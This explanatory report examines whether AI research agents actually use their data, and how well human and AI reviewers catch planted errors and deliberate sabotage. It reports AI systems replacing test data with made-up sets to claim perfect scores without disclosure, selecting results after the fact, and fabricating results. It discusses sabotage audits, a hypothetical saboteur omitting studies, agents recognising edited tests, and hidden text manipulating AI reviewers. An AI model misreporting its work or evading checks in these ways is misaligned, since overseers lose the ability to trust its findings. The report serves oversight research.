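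One question is which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. PECAM1 scores highest in the original file. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. They reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 scored highest.

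| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data could not decide | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| All other runs (11) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs were right on the original data, and all 16 still chose PECAM1 when the file contained no PECAM1. Claude Opus 5.5 detected that the gene was missing and chose it as "the only option left", since the other three options are well-known markers of other cells. The two GPT-5.6-Terra runs also appear to have used elimination, because their answers followed the data once PAX7 became a plausible candidate. Only the three Haiku runs responded to both changes. Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts an answer only if it is correct on the original data, changes or comes with a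 warning when the evidence is removed, and follows the data when the evidence is reversed. On this question, ordinary accuracy is 100 per cent and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or about 19 per cent.

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy with the data and 83 per cent without any data. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
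|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The harmless edits changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation doesn't explain these results. The least accurate model, Haiku, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was removed but didn't warn that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required this warning, every agent scored between 17 and 28 per cent.

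### Why one run cannot settle the matter

Zhang and Li prove that a reviewer can't find out whether an answer came from the data by reading the agent's code and reasoning, however closely. Suppose an agent loads the tendon file, computes the statistic correctly and answers PECAM1. It might be an agent that would have answered PAX7 if the values had been swapped, or one that would have answered PECAM1 whatever the calculation showed. Both would produce the same transcript, so a reviewer who sees only the transcript has to give both the same verdict. Similarly, if a thermometer reads 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, nobody can tell whether it is stuck until someone heats the room.

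A transcript can't show that an agent's answer came from the data, but it can sometimes rule this out, for example if the agent never opened the file.

This limit matters when a laboratory checks a sample of an agent's answers, finds them correct, and decides to trust the rest. If the agent was relying on prior knowledge, its record on familiar questions is weak evidence of how it will do on a new one. The limit matters less to someone checking a single answer, who can recompute the statistic and see what the data support.

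### Prior knowledge against the data

An agent that keeps PECAM1 after the swap is not necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose a biologist is 99.9 per cent sure that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells. If that is true, there is still a 1 per cent chance that a file will look like the swapped one, because somebody mislabelled the genes. If it is false, the file is certain to look that way. The odds in favour of PECAM1 are then

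999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 to 1,

so the biologist should still choose it. But their confidence has dropped from 99.9 to about 91 per cent, and they ought to report the conflict. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. Agents also followed reversals that would look ordinary to a biologist, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than the others (67 per cent, against 61 per cent overall for the Claude models). The clearest fault in these runs is therefore an error of omission. The agent may have had a good reason to distrust the file, but the reader never learns that there was anything to distrust.

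To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without the data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. When the evidence was reversed, the share of runs that followed it rose from 58 to 93 per cent. So the agents could analyse the data well enough, but they often answered from memory when they could see the real names. Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was missing, because agents could still eliminate options.

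A laboratory could use the same method in alignment research. Before an AI analyses an experiment on evaluation awareness, someone could replace the labels "steered" and "unsteered" with codes, or swap them and see whether the conclusion reverses. This takes one extra run, and nobody has to judge the quality of the reasoning. However, an AI trying to sabotage the work might recognise that the file had been edited, just as a model may recognise a safety test.

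Automated reviewers were bad at spotting the problem. Zhang and Li gave AI judges the question, the original answer key and a condensed transcript, without mentioning that the data might have changed. A judge based on Opus 5.5 preferred a run that followed the reversed evidence over one that didn't only 12 per cent of the time. Telling it that matching the key was not enough raised this to 83 per cent. The agents' own reports were more useful. Agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in 84 per cent of the runs that followed the reversed data, but in only 13 per cent of the runs that kept the old answer. If an agent is honest, a reviewer can therefore learn a lot by asking it how well the data support its answer.

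Eighteen multiple-choice questions are a small sample, and the listed options make it easy to answer by elimination. Real research questions rarely come with a list of options, but they often have a widely expected answer, which can likewise lead an agent away from the data.

### Familiar laws in invented universes

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) set up the same conflict in physics by simulating universes where a familiar law is slightly wrong. In one of them, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, so doubling the distance cuts the force to about a fifth instead of a quarter. An agent built on Claude Code received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to state the law. Chauhan scored the agent's answer separately on how well it predicted new data and on whether it was the true law.

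In 20 trials in altered universes, the agent's law predicted well 8 times and was correct 5 times. With altered drag, where resistance grows with speed to the power 1.6, all five laws predicted well but only one was correct. In one of these trials, the agent's own analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, close to the truth, but the agent reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. This wrong law passed the prediction test with errors of 0.02 and 0.08, below the limit of 0.10. A reviewer who relied on that test alone would have accepted the law and missed the 1.54 in the analysis.

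With altered gravity, the agent found the right law in four of five trials, so it could give up even Newton's law of gravity when the data contradicted it. In one trial it did so because the orbit slowly rotated, which an inverse-square force between two bodies would not produce. Only one of the agent's laws predicted the orbits accurately, though, and small errors in the other numbers may have grown over many orbits.

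Chauhan had planned 60 trials but had graded only 22, and only two of those were in universes with the familiar laws. That is too few for comparison, so the results can't show that familiarity caused the failures. The altered laws may instead have been hard to find, and Chauhan had not finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to identify them.

### How far a belief should move

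An agent can also respond to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured this with biological hypotheses such as "this drug reduces the activity of this gene in this type of cancer cell". They hid the result of the real experiment that showed whether each hypothesis was true, gave the model up to 16 results from related experiments, and asked it for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

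Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol put the true one higher about three times in four. Their probabilities were much less useful. Igoe and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were true, so somebody who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that. They tended to give probabilities that were too low, which is partly a matter of expectations, because a model that assumes most such hypotheses fail would make this mistake even if it read every result correctly.

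Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured the size of each change in belief, which doesn't depend on the model's initial belief. On average, supporting results raised the models' confidence and contrary results lowered it, but the changes were too large. For example, a model overreacts if it multiplies the odds by nine after a result that should triple them. The order in which results arrived also affected some models' conclusions, although the same evidence should lead to the same belief in any order.

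Models may give too little weight to evidence against familiar claims and too much to evidence on questions where they have no strong prior. This would reconcile their overreaction with the finding that agents stick to their answers. No study here tested this by varying how familiar the hypothesis was and measuring how much the models' answers changed.

Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, with a reward based on the Brier score, and its stated probabilities became much more accurate. A variant that outputs a probability directly reached a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained that variant on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, it kept a sensible scale of probabilities but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The method also needs thousands of hypotheses already known to be true or false. Biologists have these, but developers have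 no comparable set of overall safety assessments that later proved right or wrong.

### Making agents record their beliefs

A reviewer has trouble seeing what changed an agent's beliefs when they are scattered through a long transcript. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a protocol that makes the agent record each hypothesis with an initial probability and a written reason. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and nobody can erase an entry. The agent may mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less.

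Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. In three runs without it, an agent that planned in the usual way spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. With the protocol, agents regularly went from test to evidence to a changed belief. One hypothesis was that differences in size and bonding between atoms could order a crystal even without a difference in charge. Confidence in it rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. Confidence in another hypothesis, based on a textbook electronic mechanism, fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

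Such a record also lets a reviewer calculate how strongly the agent weighed a result. In one case, the agent lowered a hypothesis's probability from 0.35 to 0.16 when it attached a piece of evidence. The odds went from 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 to 0.16/0.84 ≈ 0.19, so the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times more likely if the hypothesis was false than if it was true. The reviewer can then ask whether the experiment justifies that ratio, a narrower question than whether the final conclusion is sound.

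An important weakness of the protocol is that the agent decides whether its own evidence is trustworthy and chooses the new probability. The agent never overturned a hypothesis that started above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that it may have judged those hypotheses well, or may not have tested them hard enough. Also, if an agent ran a test that went against its hypothesis and never attached the result, the record would still look complete. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the record with a separate log of every experiment, if the agent can't edit that log.

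The comparison showed that agents with the protocol worked differently from agents without it, but not that they reached more accurate conclusions. A related system gives some reason to expect that they might. *EvoSCM* (2026) has an agent maintain several competing causal models and revise them as results arrive, and reports that this agent explained and predicted more accurately than ordinary agents in three domains. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) adds a step in which the system evaluates each new hypothesis against all the earlier evidence, which should help when an agent forgets evidence it collected.

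Ríos-García and colleagues are more pessimistic about such tools. In their analysis, the software around the model accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite this result but still recommend a lasting record of beliefs. These positions are compatible because Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two simple set-ups, which differed mainly in how the agent called its tools. A protocol that controls when a belief may change is a much bigger intervention. Such a protocol still depends on the model, however. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's tests, GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36 per cent open on average.

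### Newer models and larger bodies of evidence

These studies show no clear improvement with newer models. The later studies used different tasks and measures from those of Ríos-García and colleagues, so comparing their results can't establish a trend. Newer models are certainly better at analysis, but Zhang and Li's results suggest that they also know more of the answers in advance, which can make it hard to tell whether they are using the data. *DISCERN* (2026) tested eight models on 203 life-science tasks, some with evidence that conflicts with established expectations, and concluded that agents cannot yet analyse data reliably on their own. Stronger models have come out since these studies.

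Much less is known about how well AI systems combine many studies, the part of weighing evidence that an overall safety assessment depends on most. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems a database of about 140,000 articles and the research questions from 86 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies on one question. The best search method found 91.7 per cent of the available studies that the human reviewers had included, but the systems' final reports listed at most 51.2 per cent. The systems' conclusions matched the human reviewers' in direction (positive, negative or mixed) in 51 to 62 per cent of cases.

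When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the correct studies, its reports still listed just 48 per cent of them, so poor searching was not the main cause of the omissions. An unlisted study may still have influenced the conclusion, but a reader cannot tell whether it did.

Leaving out half the studies does limited harm if the choice is random. Suppose 20 equally good studies test whether a training method makes models less honest, and ten find that it does. A random ten will usually include about five on each side. A saboteur could list only the ten that found no harm, describe each one accurately, and reach the opposite conclusion from someone who had read all 20. People can catch the omission if the AI has to give a reason for every study it excluded. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system that also automates the statistical part of a meta-analysis, lets people inspect these reasons.

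*MetaSyn* did not test whether the systems could combine the numbers correctly. Nor did any of these experiments give an AI several studies with the same hidden flaw and check whether it counted them as independent, the mistake that makes correlated evidence so misleading. Researchers could extend Zhang and Li's approach to test this by showing an AI ten results that agree, in one version from ten separate datasets and in another from ten analyses of the same dataset. Its confidence should be lower in the second version. The test would be easy to score if the files listed the source of the data, but in alignment research the shared flaw may be an assumption not recorded in any file.

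## Experiments on whether people catch the mistakes

To estimate *d*, the chance that a person notices an error, researchers have to know how many errors a text contains, so they usually plant some. Medical journals tested their own reviewers this way long before AI systems wrote papers. Their results are a useful baseline because a laboratory that does all its research without AI still relies on people to check it.

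### Journal reviewers

In 1998 Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers an invented manuscript containing ten major errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research, reports that the 203 reviewers found about a third of these errors, and that 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reviewer could have found this error in weighing evidence by comparing the manuscript's results with its conclusions. *The Peer Review Process* reports that in the same year Godlee and two colleagues planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

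Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a bigger test with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer was sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent of the major errors. They found about one in five of the minor errors, according to figures from the same study cited by Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*.

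Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an error where the method of assigning patients to treatments is not properly random. Assigning patients is part of designing the test, so this error belongs to the stage of deriving predictions. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not. Reviewers did particularly badly on errors about the study's context, perhaps because finding those takes knowledge of other research.

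Houghton points out that some reviewers recommended rejection before they had found all the errors. Someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third, so the averages probably understate what reviewers can do. But a partial list is less useful when an AI wrote the paper, because the AI can correct the two flaws within minutes and resubmit, leaving the subtler ones for the next reviewer.

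Training reviewers doesn't help much. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a self-taught package, and both had only small effects. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Reviewers also check some results more carefully than others. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher, although the methods were the same. If reviewers of safety research behave similarly, they will be least careful with the results they hope for, such as a finding that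 a new model is safe.

Journals usually send a paper to several reviewers, but this helps less than it might seem. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given error, and they work independently, three of them together will find

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent.

Suppose instead that half the errors are conspicuous, and each reviewer has a 55 per cent chance of detecting them, while half are subtle, with a 5 per cent chance. Each reviewer still finds 30 per cent of the errors on average. Three reviewers together find 91 per cent of the conspicuous errors and 14 per cent of the subtle ones, which is only 53 per cent overall because the extra reviewers mostly find the same errors again.

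### Four faults in automated research

AI scientist systems carry out a whole project, from the idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two that do machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults that can make a method look better than it is. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't rely on memory. A program had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

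The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets researchers use to test a method. Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and shuffled their order. In some runs they also listed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Each system had to choose four. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the difficulty levels without the scores, but when it could see them, the share of easy datasets among its choices rose from 18 to 47 per cent. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice.

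Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, in which a method learns from the data meant for testing it, by giving 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples the wrong label. A method that had never seen those labels could not be expected to score above about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system learned from the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs because it had replaced the data with a smaller set or one it made up. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. The researchers knew that 100 per cent was impossible because they had set the limit themselves, but a reader of an ordinary paper has no such limit to compare the score with.

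To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally good measures of success and mislabelled the test data so that one would look worse. A system biased towards flattering results would have reported whichever measure came out higher. When a particular measure came first in its instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the other was more flattering. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 30 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the setting, and often used one of its own instead. These choices look arbitrary, but Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was trying to mislead.

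The clearest fault was selection after the fact, which means trying several methods on the test data and reporting the one that did best. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods using separate validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished projects and asked which was best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the project with the best validation score had the worst test score, and asked again. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the project with the worst validation score before the reversal, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose the project with the best validation score 78.5 per cent of the time before the reversal and 43.5 per cent afterwards.

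Choosing the method with the highest test score inflates the reported score, even if all the methods are equally good. Suppose five methods would each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, and the test has 1,000 questions. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.4 points, so the highest of the five scores will average 71.7 per cent. With 100 such methods, the highest will average about 73.6 per cent. If a paper reports only the highest score, readers cannot tell how many methods were tested.

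### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a checker could find these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without it. The checker saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and complete logs of the system's actions. The table shows how often the checker reported a fault.

| Fault | Stage | Paper alone: faulty projects | Paper alone: sound projects | With logs and code: faulty projects | With logs and code: sound projects |
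|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | Deriving predictions | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | Deriving predictions | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | Deriving predictions or weighing evidence | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | Weighing evidence | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Luo and colleagues do not use these stage labels themselves. Choosing a benchmark is part of choosing a test. Leakage violates the test's auxiliary assumption that the method has never seen the data, although a leak caused by a coding error is better described as a failure of execution. Choosing a metric is part of the design if researchers do it beforehand, but part of weighing evidence if they do it after seeing the results.

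With the paper alone, the checker was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. For data leakage, it flagged more sound projects than faulty ones. With the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time. The improvement was large for all four faults. Selection after the fact remained the hardest to catch, since a reader has to notice which results the paper leaves out, and the checker still missed a third of the cases.

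The checker was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these rates do not measure how often people catch the mistakes. Its prompt also specified which fault to look for and gave rules for recognising it, which made the task much easier than judging whether anything was wrong. But the figures for the paper alone may be too low. Luo and colleagues created many of the examples of leakage and metric misuse by editing a project's code and logs, and if the paper was left unchanged, it contained no fault to find.

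Reviewers seem to have a strong case for demanding logs and code, because an AI's paper can be a poor record of its work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark whose developers found fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases they inspected. Logs are also the only place a reviewer could find experiments that a system ran but never reported.

None of the four faults belongs to hypothesis generation, because Luo and colleagues gave the systems their research task. A log would help a reviewer find hypotheses that the system generated and dropped, but not those it never generated.

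### AI systems as reviewers

If people miss two thirds of major errors, AI reviewers in late 2025 did not do much better. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 cases in which researchers used language models to insert an error that undermines one of a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model tested, identified 39 per cent of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper.

Results from 2026 are higher, although the errors were of different kinds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the errors too easily in Litvak's first attempt, so Litvak had to make the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion, for example, removed a sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. On the harder test, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst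 caught 30.

Together, eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statements that they had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure and exclusion. The missing statements should have made a careful reviewer wonder whether the authors had tried many analyses and picked the best one to publish after seeing the results, but no system raised this concern.

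Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times. The repeats caught no additional errors, whereas combining different models caught many more. A laboratory that checks research with several copies of one model therefore gains much less than one that uses models from several developers, and it may gain least if that same model did the research.

The comments also take time to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the rest may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't check those comments.

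Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as detection. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and had twelve AI reviewers read both the altered papers and clean copies. Most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10 per cent. The next table gives the highest detection rate among the twelve for each type of error.

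| Type of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematical | 76% | 91% |
| General, such as methods that contradict the results | 82% | 84% |
| Misreported citations | 47% | 60% |

People seem to be bad at the kind of checking that AI systems do best. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95 per cent of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. An AI reviewer can recalculate every figure in a paper, and in astrophysics the system that found 91 per cent of the numerical errors did so by writing and running its own checks.

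Misreported citations were the hardest errors to catch because the evidence is in another document. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, retrieves and reads the cited papers. In astrophysics it caught 47 per cent of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27 per cent. In machine learning, several systems did about as well as Skepthical, apparently because the literature was already in the models' training data. The astrophysics result is more worrying for an overall safety assessment, which depends on the findings of many other studies, including some too recent to be in a model's training data.

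The choice of model matters a great deal. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 per cent. Newer models may well catch more, but a laboratory would have to plant its own errors to find out how many.

Zubeldia and colleagues chose to test only objective errors that a reviewer can point to in the text, so their test did not cover judgments about what a result means. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of projects by statistics graduate students. The AI reviewers were good at catching faulty code and invalid methods of inference that people often overlooked, but they were worse than people at interpreting the statistics and at criticism that required knowledge of the subject. The two groups found largely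 different problems, so using both should catch more than using either alone.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a benchmark called SPOT that instead uses real errors from papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. Luo and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models struggle to identify errors reliably. The models tested date from 2025. SPOT also leaves out the most elusive errors, because authors can only correct errors that somebody noticed.

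An author can influence an AI reviewer in ways that would not work on a person. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, text hidden in a submission can manipulate the review. Human authors have already tried this, and an AI could do the same to get its work approved.

### Omissions and checklists

Both people and AI systems have trouble noticing what is missing from a paper, but they do much better with a list of what should be there. In medicine, CONSORT is the standard list of items that every report of a randomised trial should contain. In a study of 120 such reports, early-career researchers who checked each item on the list caught 84 per cent of the inadequately reported items, while the journals' usual reviewers caught 19 per cent. The early-career researchers also wrongly objected to 37 per cent of the adequately reported items, compared with 20 per cent for the usual reviewers.

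A laboratory could write a similar list for AI research. The list might require every report to state how many methods the system tried, which data it excluded and when it chose its metrics. Reviewers would notice any missing answers and could check the others against the logs. The list would help most with deriving predictions and weighing evidence, because researchers know many of the choices a report on those stages should disclose. It could also remind reviewers to ask for alternative hypotheses, but it couldn't supply them.

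### Detecting sabotage

Two audits in 2026 used deliberately sabotaged research, whereas in the tests described above nobody had tried to hide the errors from a determined search. In November, Shenoy and colleagues reported that human auditors with AI assistance scored 0.59 at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance. These auditors fully identified 17 per cent of the planted flaws and missed minor flaws somewhat more often than major ones. In the earlier audit, the best AI auditor scored 0.77 and put the right correction first 42 per cent of the time. Auditors in that study caught coding errors more easily than poor design choices and omissions.

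The scale is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the auditor found a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation would give 1. For example, if an auditor gives three sabotaged projects suspicion scores of 80, 50 and 30 per cent, and three honest ones 60, 40 and 20 per cent, the sabotaged project with 80 scores higher than all three honest ones, the one with 50 scores higher than two, and the one with 30 scores higher than one. The sabotaged project therefore has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67.

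The score of 0.59 is uncertain because there were so few projects. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so the human auditors may have been no better than chance or may have been moderately good at detecting sabotage. Several AI auditors probably did better. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 0.73 and fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws, although it could not run experiments.

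The human auditors had the logs and the code, which had greatly helped Luo and colleagues' checker. But that checker was looking for a specified fault, one of four, while the auditors had to consider anything that might have led the study to a wrong conclusion. A human expert was also trying to evade detection by them. Logs and code seem necessary for this kind of checking but far from sufficient.

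### Why most alarms would be false

The AUROC measures how well an auditor ranks projects, but a laboratory also has to choose a threshold for acting on its suspicions. In the November audit, a threshold of 54 per cent suspicion would have flagged 51 per cent of the audits of sabotaged projects and 31 per cent of the audits of honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30 per cent would have raised those figures to 82 per cent and 73 per cent.

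How many of these alarms would be real depends on how common sabotage is. If a share *p* of projects is sabotaged, and the auditor flags a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, then

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The auditors knew that half of the projects in the audit had been sabotaged. In a real laboratory the share would presumably be much smaller. The table uses the 54 per cent threshold, with *h* = 0.51 and *f* = 0.31.

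| Share of projects that are sabotaged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

If 100 of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, the auditors would flag 51 of them, but they would also flag 3,069 of the 9,900 honest projects. A manager who received one of these 3,120 alarms should still think the project was almost certainly honest. For half of the alarms to be real, the auditors would have to cut their false alarm rate from 31 per cent to about 0.5 per cent while still catching as much sabotage.

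The rarity of sabotage is only part of the problem. The auditors were about 1.6 times (0.51/0.31) as likely to flag a sabotaged project as an honest one, so an alarm should multiply the odds of sabotage by only 1.6. An alarm from an auditor who was 100 times as likely to flag a sabotaged project would raise the same 1 per cent suspicion to about 50 per cent.

Honest errors are easier to deal with than sabotage because they are common. Suppose that 40 per cent of an AI's projects contain one of the faults that Luo and colleagues studied. With the logs and code, their checker flagged 78 per cent of faulty projects and 30 per cent of sound ones, so a reviewer who followed up its alarms would find a real fault about 63 per cent of the time. A false alarm also does less harm, because the laboratory only has to check a calculation or repeat a run, whereas a false alarm about sabotage might lead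 it to stop using the model.

A laboratory could take a second, closer look at each project flagged for sabotage. If each second look took 90 minutes, the time each auditor had in the November study, following up 3,120 alarms would take 4,680 hours, or about 92 hours for each sabotaged project among those flagged. The first round of audits would already have taken 15,000 hours and missed 49 of the 100 sabotaged projects.

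### The supply of checkers

Catching mistakes also takes enough people to look for them. Litvak observes that AI is starting to increase the number of papers, and that people lack the attention to review them all. If AI speeds up proposing hypotheses more than testing them, untested hypotheses will pile up too.

A shortage of reviewers lets more errors through. The three journal reviewers together found 53 per cent of a paper's errors. If AI tripled the number of papers and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get one reviewer, who would find 30 per cent. Reviewers would miss 70 per cent of errors instead of 47 per cent, on three times as many papers, so more than four times as many errors would get through. This assumes that the AI's papers are no worse than the human ones and that their errors are no harder to spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives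 reasons to doubt the second assumption.

A backlog of hypotheses is fairly harmless while everybody knows they are untested. It becomes dangerous when a laboratory clears it by hurrying reviews, or by letting AI systems test the hypotheses and judge the results without a check, because untested ideas then turn into conclusions that others rely on.

AI reviewers can partly make up for the shortage. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents a paper, so a laboratory could afford to have several different models check every number and derivation before a person reads the report. People could then focus on noticing what a report leaves out and judging whether its results support its conclusions, the tasks AI reviewers do worst. Baxt's human reviewers weren't good at these tasks either, so people would have to use the time saved to read fewer reports more carefully.

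## Case reports from automated science and mathematics

Most reports of automated discovery give no error rate, because a team that uses an AI system on an open problem, unlike researchers who plant errors in a paper, does not know how many errors there are to find. The report on Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data, is an exception. Its developers asked experts to score a sample of the system's claims and published the scores by type of claim.

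### How experts scored Kosmos

Kosmos receives a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others search the literature, and the system uses a shared record of their results to choose its next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final report cites the code or paper that supports it.

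Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports, but did not show the scientists the original code or the cited papers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | What the expert did | Statements that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same data again | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Searched for published support | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
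| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

Synthesis statements interpret the results, so they are the closest of the three to weighing evidence. Because there are only 19 of them, the true share that would hold up could plausibly be from about 36 to 77 per cent. Kosmos is probably worse at interpreting results than at producing them, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

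The synthesis score also covers only the last step of the reasoning. For these statements, the experts received a summary of the relevant results and had to assume it was correct. A statement passed if it followed reasonably from the summary, even if the summary was wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on one result from the data analysis, and errors in the result and in the inference are independent. The chance that both hold up is then

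0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 50 per cent,

and if the conclusion rests on two such results, it falls to about 42 per cent.

One of the failed synthesis statements came from a study of mice with cooled brains. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 per cent of one type of membrane fat in the cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in mice kept warm. Kosmos described this "modest yet coherent" shift as a way of adapting to cold. The expert objected that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 per cent, and that such a small change might not protect a membrane at all. This objection would stand even if every number in the statement's summary were right.

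One data-analysis statement from the same study failed for a different reason. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between this fat and a molecule called carnosine, apparently because it had mixed up the values of some of the mice. The expert found only a weak correlation, which could easily have been due to chance. Rerunning Kosmos's code would probably have produced the same wrong answer. A laboratory that asks for an AI's code therefore also needs people to redo some of the analyses independently.

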